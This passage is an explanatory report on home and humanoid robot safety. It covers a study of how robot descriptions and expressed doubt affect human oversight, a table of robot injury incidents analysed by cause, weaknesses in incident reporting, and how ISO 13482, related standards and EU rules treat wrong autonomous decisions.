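The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
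| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same description, with doubt added when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

People who saw the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they could compare it with what the person had asked for. Expressing doubt in the right places helped further, but the researchers chose those places by looking up which moves were wrong, which no real robot can do.

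When the AI's own uncertainty determined which moves were marked as doubtful, the benefit mostly disappeared. Of the 42 moves it marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, which is hardly better than marking moves at random, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. Marking correct moves as doubtful lowered people's acceptance of them from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the unmarked wrong moves, perhaps because they took the lack of a mark as a sign of confidence.

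Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed doubt can do more harm than good. Whether it does depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When the description included the AI's own doubt, people accepted about four fewer wrong moves and questioned about seven more correct ones per 100 moves. That would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong move caused 60 units of harm and questioning a correct one caused 3, although the drop in accepted wrong moves was small enough to be chance.

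The trade-off would be much worse for a reliable robot. In the researchers' wider tests, a rule that voiced doubt whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of correct ones. If the rule flagged similar shares for a robot that errs in 2.5% of its tasks, the robot would voice doubt in about 450 of every 1,000 tasks, and its owner would soon learn to ignore the warnings because only about 16 of them would point to real errors.

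A plain description avoids this problem. In the puzzle study, it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of correct ones. If a robot says "I'm putting the letter in the top drawer", a listener who wanted the letter left on the stairs can catch the mistake even if the robot has not detected it.

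## Recorded incidents of robots hurting people and damaging property

A robot that kicks a child is more likely to make the news than one that puts a letter in the wrong drawer. Most of the injuries that reporters have documented since late 2025 happened at demonstrations and shows in China, where humanoids danced or did martial arts close to a crowd. These robots were there to entertain people rather than help them, but their accidents provide most of the recent evidence about what goes wrong when humanoids move among the public.

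The incidents have several causes. A robot may run a fixed routine that doesn't account for people, fail to notice someone, or lose control of its movements. A person operating it may make a mistake. The robot may also misread what someone wants, and only this cause counts as a goal error.

| Date and place | Machine | Harm | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, Changwon, South Korea | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sucked in the hair of a woman lying on the floor | Failure to notice her |
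| July 2016, Palo Alto, California | Knightscope K5 security robot | Toddler fell and had minor injuries | Disputed |
| November 2016, Shenzhen, China | "Little Chubby", a children's robot | Smashed a glass booth and injured a visitor | Operator |
| July 2022, Moscow | Chess-playing robot arm | Broke a seven-year-old's finger | Fixed routine |
| November 2025, Xiangyang, China | Unitree humanoid | Kicked a girl of five, who lost four teeth | Operator |
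| Reported December 2025, China | Unitree G1 humanoid | Kicked an engineer | Copying a person's movements |
| February 2026, Chengdu, China | Humanoid about 1.6 metres tall | Knocked down and bruised an elderly person | Loss of control |
| March 2026, Linyi, China | Humanoid | Hit a boy with its leg | Fixed routine |
| March 2026, Shaanxi, China | Humanoid, probably a G1 | Hit a boy in the face | Fixed routine |
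| April 2026, Xi'an, China | Humanoid | Pulled a student into a hug | Unknown |
| June 2026, Urumqi, China | Humanoid, probably a G1 | Kicked a boy in the stomach | Fixed routine |

### Routines that take no account of people

The case in Linyi shows most clearly how a fixed routine can hurt someone. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes four humanoid robots performing on a stage in a shopping mall. Staff had put up a cordon and kept telling people to stay back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot was partway through a martial-arts sequence when its leg hit a boy. The company that rented out the robots said a robot can't promptly stop performing once it has received a command.

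If that is right, nothing the boy did could have changed what the robot did next. The robot had no estimate of what he wanted. A perfect model of children's intentions would have helped only if the robot could also stop mid-kick.

A robot in Shaanxi was dancing in a cordoned-off area on 21 March when its outstretched arms hit a boy standing nearby. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that handlers moved in at once to pull it away, but it continued its programmed routine. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the injury to a failure to detect the child. However, the robot may not have been checking for people at all, and better cameras help only if the routine can respond to what they detect.

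A humanoid robot in a clown wig kicked a boy on 1 June during a Children's Day event at the botanical garden in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026) describes a pre-programmed display based on kung fu. But the boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Both accounts can be true, because an operator can decide where the robot stands and when a routine starts, while the program controls the movements that follow.

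The organisers said the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need to stay in hospital. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* notes the lack of clear barriers and says nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The most likely explanation for the Urumqi incident is that the robot was following a fixed routine, but this is unconfirmed.

### Mistakes by the people in control

The most serious of the recent injuries happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, where a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. The fullest account is *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Ziniu News (紫牛新闻). A kindergarten class was standing around the robot. The girl's mother, who has watched the museum's security footage several times, says that the robot approached under a worker's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun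 round. Her daughter was standing still. The kick cut the girl's lip and knocked out one tooth. A second tooth came loose and fell out, and she lost two more during treatment.

The museum said that the operator, who worked for the contractor running the museum, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, and that the robot was still at the training and rehearsal stage. Local authorities gave much the same explanation, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). No other recent case has come closer to an official finding.

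That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The mother points out that there was no solid barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children. An operator's mistake also doesn't explain why the robot would carry out a spinning kick with a five-year-old within reach. The cause affects who pays. A lawyer quoted by 胡 says the manufacturer would owe nothing without evidence of a defect.

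*Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (OECD, 2025) describes a different kind of human control, in which the robot was copying human movements when it kicked and injured the engineer. The OECD's monitor treats this as a malfunction, but a robot that copies a kick accurately can also hurt anyone in the way.

The organisers of a technology fair in Shenzhen said that an operator had pressed the wrong button, which sent the robot Little Chubby forwards into the glass. This is one of the few recorded incidents that also involved damage to property. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes another, in March 2026, when a dancing robot at a California restaurant sent plates and food flying. The article doesn't establish what went wrong.

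### Losing control or failing to notice someone

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), describes a humanoid robot that suddenly left its preset path while performing in a Chengdu shopping mall and moved towards the crowd. Nothing separated the robot from the audience, and an elderly person in the front row couldn't get out of the way in time. The report doesn't explain why the robot changed course. Leaving the preset path fits a loss of control better than a fixed routine, though an operator's mistake could look the same.

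NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes another apparent loss of control, at a school sports day in Xinjiang. A robot tripped over itself and began throwing kicks at the performers around it, who backed away. The article says the number of people confused the robot but cites no evidence, and the fall alone could explain the kicks.

The accounts of the Palo Alto case conflict. Knightscope, which makes the security robot, said its robot swerved to avoid the toddler, who then ran backwards into its path, and that the robot stopped before he fell. His mother said the robot hit him and kept going. If the company is right, the robot detected the child but couldn't predict where he would run. If the mother is right, it either failed to detect him or failed to respond.

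The vacuum cleaner in Changwon is the only machine in the table that hurt someone at home. It sucked up a woman's hair, and firefighters had to free her hair from the machine. Cleaning the floor was the right goal, but the robot did not distinguish her hair from anything else lying there. This was an execution error, and more information about what she wanted would not have helped unless the robot could also detect her.

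### Did any robot misread a person's intention?

The incident with the student in Xi'an is the best candidate for a goal error. The robot was performing at a university sports meet when it moved towards her and hugged her, and staff had to pull it away. If it had inferred from how she stood or moved that she wanted a hug, this would be the kind of goal error that unprompted help makes possible.

No public evidence shows that the robot inferred that the student wanted a hug. A member of the university's staff denied that the hug was pre-programmed and said that "the robot made a mistake", according to News Arena (2026). An expert quoted by Ticong pointed to faults in motion control or execution, or to too few safeguards on site, and thought it more important to ask why the robot could still touch somebody after it had begun to behave abnormally. An operator could also have caused the hug.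 The video alone can't show the cause, because a robot that misread the student as wanting a hug might look much the same as one that lurched forward with its arms out.

The chess robot in Moscow pinned a boy's finger when he reached for the board before the arm had finished its turn. A chess official said that the boy had broken the safety rules by not waiting. The robot misread him only in a loose sense. It moved as if he would keep his hand away, apparently because its designers had assumed that players would take turns, but there is no sign that it was estimating what he would do.

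A broader definition of goal errors could include designers' assumptions, but it would also cover the dancing robots, whose programmers assumed that nobody would come within reach. The term would no longer distinguish robots that make false inferences from those that make no inferences.

So none of the incidents in the table is a clear goal error. The clearest real example in earlier chapters is still the one in which a software agent, rather than a robot, bought eggs for a man who only wanted to compare prices.

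### What the lack of goal errors means

These incidents are not evidence that robots are already injuring people by misreading what they want. Better goal inference would probably have prevented few, if any, of the injuries in the table. A solid barrier would probably have prevented most of those at shows, and a robot that could notice a child and stop mid-kick might have prevented several.

The record is also poor evidence that goal errors are rare or harmless, because so few robots have had the chance to make them. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 homes each had a robot that acted on inferred goals, and that each robot seriously injured someone through a goal error once every 2,000 years on average. After one year, the chance that no such injury had happened would be 61%. If only one injury in ten became public, the chance of finding none in the record would be 95%. At the same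 rate, 100,000 robots would cause about 50 serious injuries a year.

Many of the robots are at shows, so the incidents don't establish that robots are more dangerous there than elsewhere. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that manufacturers have shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter, and few humanoids are in homes yet.

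These incidents show how much harm a wrong movement can cause. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, and a Unitree humanoid in Xiangyang knocked out a child's tooth with one kick. A robot that struck someone with the same force because of a goal error would hurt them just as badly. The incidents therefore give some idea of L, the loss from a wrong act, but almost no information about p, the chance that the robot's guess is right.

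### Why the record is so thin

News coverage depends more on whether there is a striking video than on how badly someone was hurt. The boy in Urumqi was not seriously injured, but outlets in several countries covered the kick within days. The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth, and her case drew wide attention only in August 2026, more than nine months after the injury, while her family and the contractor were still arguing about compensation. They then settled on undisclosed terms, so no court will examine what happened.

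Less serious harm often goes unreported outside the trade. A man who used to rent out robots for shows told 胡 that colleagues' machines had bumped into children. He said operators need no licence and a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two. If collisions in front of an audience can go unreported, a misplaced bowl in a private kitchen will almost certainly not be recorded. The extra work and lost objects seen in simulated homes could therefore be common in real homes long before any database included them.

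A viral clip may also leave out the moments before the injury, who was holding the remote control and what instruction the robot had. Some coverage adds errors. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says beneath its headline that engineers found the Urumqi robot to be working "as intended", but it quotes no engineer. A viewer's comment that NDTV reprinted claimed instead that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing".

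To identify a goal error, an investigator would need data from inside the robot showing which goals its software considered, what probability it assigned to each, and whether the robot's movement followed from those probabilities. Manufacturers and operators usually hold any such records. The family in Xiangyang repeatedly asked for the robot's operating log, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but 紫牛新闻 found that nobody had provided them. The lawyer quoted by 胡 says that insurers also lack data, because they have almost no past claims to base prices on and manufacturers may be unwilling to share what they have.

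### Who collects reports

The AI Incident Database gathers reports from news and other public sources and groups those about the same event. It lists five reports for the kick in Urumqi and 27 for the security robot in Palo Alto. It normally includes an incident only if it has been reported elsewhere. The exception is "variants", which share the causes, harms and AI system of a known case. Someone whose robot threw away a contract could therefore add the incident without a published report only if a similar case had already become public.

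The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news stories, and its labels can mislead anyone counting causes. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury in Xiangyang to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed an operator. It lists the robot's task as reasoning and planning. The monitor also lists "goal-driven organisation" as one of the tasks of the robot in Shaanxi, which kept dancing while people pulled at it. A researcher searching these labels for robots that had pursued the wrong goal could find both cases, although there is no evidence that either robot chose a goal.

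The dates also need checking before anyone counts incidents by date. The monitor lists the Xiangyang case under August 2026, when the news spread, nine months after the injury.

Public authorities collect reports of some injuries, but most of the reports lack the details needed to tell whether a robot misread what someone wanted. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission uses records from a sample of hospital emergency departments to estimate how many people are injured by consumer products. A nurse can note that someone fell over a robot vacuum, but not what the robot had inferred about its owner's wishes. The records also omit harms that don't send anyone to an emergency department, such as an afternoon spent looking for pills that a robot moved.

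According to the lawyer quoted by 胡, traffic police in China issue a document apportioning responsibility after a road accident, but after a robot injury there is often no trusted third party to do this, and a victim who can't reach a settlement has to go to court. Some experts told 中国新闻周刊 that operators of robots in malls, parks and schools should have to report accidents. Such a rule would reveal more injuries, but it would reveal goal errors only if the reports also included the instruction the robot received, the goal it inferred and who was in control.

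## What safety standards say about wrong robot decisions

A safety standard sets out what a manufacturer should do before it sells a robot. ISO's standard for robots that help people at home has covered wrong decisions since 2014, but only briefly. Most of its clauses concern physical hazards, such as collisions, hot surfaces and falls.

### From hazard to verification

Machine manufacturers follow a common sequence set out in ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk. They first define the machine's limits, such as who will use it and where. They then list the hazards and estimate the risk of each from how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk is too high, they change the design to remove it, add safeguards against what remains, and warn users about the rest. They also check that these measures work.

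The table applies the sequence to two hazards from a robot that tidies a kitchen.

| Step | The arm traps someone's hand | The robot puts away medicine that should stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Fingers can get caught between the arm and the counter | The robot may infer that a box of pills is clutter |
| Estimate the risk | Measure the force and compare it with known limits | Estimate how often the robot guesses wrong and what a missed dose would do to this owner |
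| Change the design | Use a weaker motor | Don't let the robot move medicine at all |
| Add a safeguard | Stop the arm on contact | Ask before moving anything that looks like medicine |
| Inform the user | Warn people to keep their hands clear | Explain what the robot may tidy away |
| Verify | Press the arm against a force gauge | Try the robot in many kitchens and count its mistakes |

The sequence works for both hazards, and some of the precautions in the second column are sensible. But a force gauge reads about the same in every kitchen, while the number of wrong guesses depends on which kitchens the manufacturer chooses and how people behave in them.

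### What ISO 13482 requires

The main standard for helping robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers personal care robots, mainly those that fetch and carry things, support a person's movements or transport people. It excludes medical robots. Under ISO's application guide, *Robotics* (2019), medical robots include those that compensate for a disability or move a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. Many of the assistive arms described earlier could therefore fall under other rules.

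ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to give particular consideration to uncertainty in the robot's decisions and to "possible hazards from wrong decisions". They must also consider differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition. After taking all their precautions, they must show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the robot's application and intended use.

Any manufacturer that claims to follow the standard must meet these requirements, but they mostly concern the process. For example, a manufacturer must consider whether its robot might put away someone's pills. If it has evidence that the risk is acceptable, it could comply even if a competitor with a similar robot reached the opposite conclusion.

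Clause 5.12 deals with "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". It starts on page 33 and runs for less than two pages, while the clause on hazards from the robot's motion runs for about eight. The application guide refers manufacturers to clause 5.12 when they decide which actions and decisions a robot can safely carry out by itself.

According to the guide, the standard assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions. An owner who uses the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. The guide's justification is that robots' decisions were still simple in 2019. It predicted that they would become more complex and that ISO would probably expand the clause.

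BSI, the British standards body, also lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards that manufacturers should assess. Its consumer brochure says that the standard doesn't cover ethical issues. One such issue is whether a robot should put away a bottle of wine because it has inferred that its owner wants to drink less.

### One test for decisions

A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2020), describes ways to test personal care robots. It lists 15 manoeuvres for testing stability while travelling, such as turning on a slope and crossing a gap. For the "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions", it lists only one test, object identification.

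That test could catch a robot that mistakes a box of pills for a box of mints, but not one that recognises the pills and wrongly infers that their owner wants them in a cupboard.

The sections on noise and surface temperature have a heading for pass/fail criteria, but the section on object identification doesn't. This omission may matter less than it seems, because some other tests also lack the heading and an annex gives information for evaluating results. BSI's *Robotics* calls the tests guidelines and says the manufacturer chooses which to run, and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment.

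### Within the limits and still wrong

The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition added the rules from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. Under these rules, a robot can slow or stop as someone comes near, or it can be allowed to touch people if the force and pressure on each part of the body stay within limits. For example, ISO/TS 15066 limited the force of a robot clamping someone's hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg.

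Suppose a home robot complies with the same limits. A woman keeps a box of heart tablets beside the kettle to remind her to take them. While she is in another room, the robot infers that she wants the counter clear. It grips the box with a force of 5 newtons, carries it at 20 cm per second and puts it on a high shelf. The robot never comes within three metres of her, but she forgets to take her tablet that evening.

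Force limits, speed limits and safe distances can't prevent this harm. ISO 13482 defines a safe state as one in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". A robot standing still beside the closed cupboard arguably meets that definition, because the danger now comes from the person not having the tablets.

More reliable safety equipment wouldn't help in the kitchen either, because no equipment has failed there. Machinery standards grade functions such as emergency stops by how often they fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849, one commonly used grade allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use.

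Factories have less of this problem because an engineer usually decides in advance what the robot will do. The workers are also mostly healthy adults with some training. A home robot has to deal with children, visitors and people whose routines change.

### Why learned decisions are hard to certify

ISO 13482 defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a robot meets its specified requirements. A speed limit can be specified as a single number, but a requirement for tidying might be "put things away unless someone needs them where they are". An engineer can't test that without deciding what people need in each case, and no list of cases would cover every home.

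Machine learning makes this harder. ISO's (2021) guidance on applying ISO 12100 to machine learning describes control systems that learn their expected behaviour through training. The developer of such a system may have thousands of examples of good tidying but no complete rule for the robot to follow.

Car manufacturers have a standard for a similar problem, ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO 21448, 2022). It covers hazards that can arise because the specification was inadequate or the system didn't perform well enough, even if no part is faulty. Putting away the tablets is a hazard of this kind. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its guidance on what manufacturers should do once the vehicles are in use would also suit robots that meet new situations after sale.

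ISO's application guide says that whoever is responsible for altering a robot's software beyond the manufacturer's specified limits must carry out a new risk assessment. This works well when a company deliberately adds a new function, such as dispensing medicine. It is less clear what should happen when a robot gradually learns from a household that things on the counter usually go in the cupboard. Nobody has chosen to alter the software in the ordinary sense, but the robot may now move tablets it previously left alone.

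Rare situations also limit what testing can establish. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot makes a seriously harmful decision in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. The robot would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without such a decision, because a robot with exactly that error rate would have a 5% chance of doing so. One robot doing 20 tasks a day would take just over four years. A hundred robots could finish in 15 days, but the manufacturer might have to repeat the test after every major update.

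Like KnowNo's guarantee, the result would hold only on average. If one task in 1,000 involved medicine left out on purpose, the 30,000 tasks would include only about 30 such cases. A robot that wrongly moved the medicine 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all 30 right. Even after passing the test, that robot would move the medicine about once every 11 days in a home where the situation came up every day.

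One response is to put a simpler safety system around the learned one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) gives guidance on this approach and on using AI inside safety functions. For example, a separate circuit can limit an arm's speed whatever the learned program commands. Such a circuit can't detect whether someone needs their tablets, but it could still limit the damage from some goal errors. If the robot's waste bin opened only when a person pressed a button, someone would have a chance to look before a wrong guess destroyed a document.

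Another response is to ask for a reasoned argument as well as test results. The University of York publishes guidance on this for autonomous systems, including those in homes. Developers build an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Part of the argument covers operation outside the conditions the system was designed for. The manufacturer of the tidying robot would therefore have to explain what happens in a household unlike those in its tests. The quality of the argument would still depend on whether anyone had thought of the tablets.

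### The revision for service robots

ISO has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots in homes and businesses. In the draft, *Robotics* (ISO, 2024), clause 4.12, "Autonomous decisions and actions", deals with wrong decisions and has sections on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification. The clause begins on page 34 and the next begins on page 35, so it is about as long as its counterpart in the 2014 edition. Although robots have become far more autonomous, the expansion forecast in the application guide is hard to see.

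The draft changes other parts more, dropping the clauses on robots that carry people and adding requirements for cyber-security, data protection and robots that use lifts. It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, so it would not apply to many robots people already own at home.

The draft's scope is also narrower, which matters for goal errors. The 2014 edition includes pets and property "where appropriate", which could cover a robot that shreds a contract. The draft is "limited primarily to human safety" and doesn't mention pets or property. The tablets still fall within this scope because a missed dose can injure someone, but a lost contract or a spoiled cake would be harder to include.

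ISO registered a final draft in July 2025, which may differ from the 2024 text. In June 2026, ISO still listed the draft as in the approval phase and the 2014 edition as current but due for revision. Intertek, a testing company, has since used the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar notice, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. That suggests the company expected publication in 2026, but it doesn't establish that ISO has published the new edition.

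### Should the standard set a pass mark?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot change each other's behaviour. For example, someone might hurry out of a robot's way and fall, even if the robot would have stopped in time.

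Lee acknowledges that ISO 13482 and related guidance recognise hazards such as incorrect decisions and unpredictable behaviour, but objects that they set no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots. Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal behaviour. Older people are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the working groups do not systematically represent them.

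The criticism is largely right about criteria and tests, since manufacturers judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable and the companion report has only the object test. It applies less well to enforcement. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a tougher clause wouldn't create an enforcement system by itself.

There are good reasons to leave some of the detail to risk assessment. ISO 13482 covers machines as different as a walking aid and a robot that serves drinks, and a wrong guess does very different damage in each case. A single permitted error rate would be too strict for the drinks robot or too lax for the walking aid. Standards also change slowly. If ISO had written detailed tests in 2014, it would probably have designed them for the simple decisions robots made then, and manufacturers might still be using them. Developers could also train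 their robots to pass a fixed set of test scenes.

These are arguments against one pass mark for every robot, but they don't justify having none. ISO could require manufacturers to state which wrong decisions they considered, how often the robot made each one in testing, and what kinds of household they tested it in. It could set stricter limits for irreversible actions. Testers could use scenes from some of the simulated danger tests described earlier, if they kept part of the set secret and regularly added new scenes.

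The choice of households would matter as much as the limit. A robot could pass the 30,000-task test because most people don't leave medicine out on purpose, but those who do may need the help most. ISO 13482 already warns that measurements from other standards may not apply to elderly people and children. Manufacturers could be as careful with data about what people want, and test separately with people who have memory problems or limited movement.

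### Standards for humanoids

Humanoids add hazards that older standards weren't written to address. Many mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, but Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that humanoids are valuable mainly because they can touch and handle things.

Standards bodies have started with balance, the problem that makes humanoids hard to stop safely. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes ISO's work on mobile industrial robots that must actively stay upright. That work will also matter to home robots, but an industrial standard can be written for a controlled workplace, so it has less need to cover vague requests or private habits.

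ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, a set of requirements common to industrial and service robots, which it listed as a working draft in April 2026. The draft describes industrial settings as workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, while people of any age or ability may use service robots. Standards for particular machines override general standards of this type where the two differ, so ISO 13482 would still take precedence for the robots it covers.

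Some of the planning for standards covers more than balance. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) includes a chapter on risks unique to humanoids. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argued that standards "must guide behavior, not just hardware". Prather was concerned that people expect emotional understanding from a machine that looks human, and may be confused when its behaviour doesn't match. A similar expectation could make goal errors worse, because someone who thinks the robot understands them may give it vaguer instructions.

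### EU rules on learned behaviour

European law makes some of these duties compulsory. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex relating the standard to the regulation. Under the regulation, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times.

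How much protection this gives depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. Putting tablets on a high shelf is clearly outside the task "carry laundry between these two rooms" but within the task "keep the home tidy". The right to correct the robot helps only if the owner notices that the tablets are gone.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A learned program that detects people and stops the arm could need this assessment, but one that decides whether the tablets are clutter might not, because the manufacturer may treat that as an ordinary household decision. The requirement to record data similarly concerns decisions by safety systems, so it may not cover the goals that the robot considered before it moved the tablets.

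It is also unclear what "self-evolving" covers. A robot that keeps learning its owner's habits seems to qualify, but one whose model stays fixed after training may not.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control.

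A single wrong guess wouldn't necessarily make the robot defective. The test is whether it provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the two sides may dispute how much safety that is because there are no agreed criteria for wrong decisions. The woman could claim for an injury caused by the missed dose, but the directive doesn't compensate people just for time spent looking for things.

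It does make some cases easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. An injured person in Europe could therefore obtain the kind of operating log that the family in Xiangyang requested without success. But if the robot never recorded which goals it considered, disclosure may not reveal why it put the tablets away.
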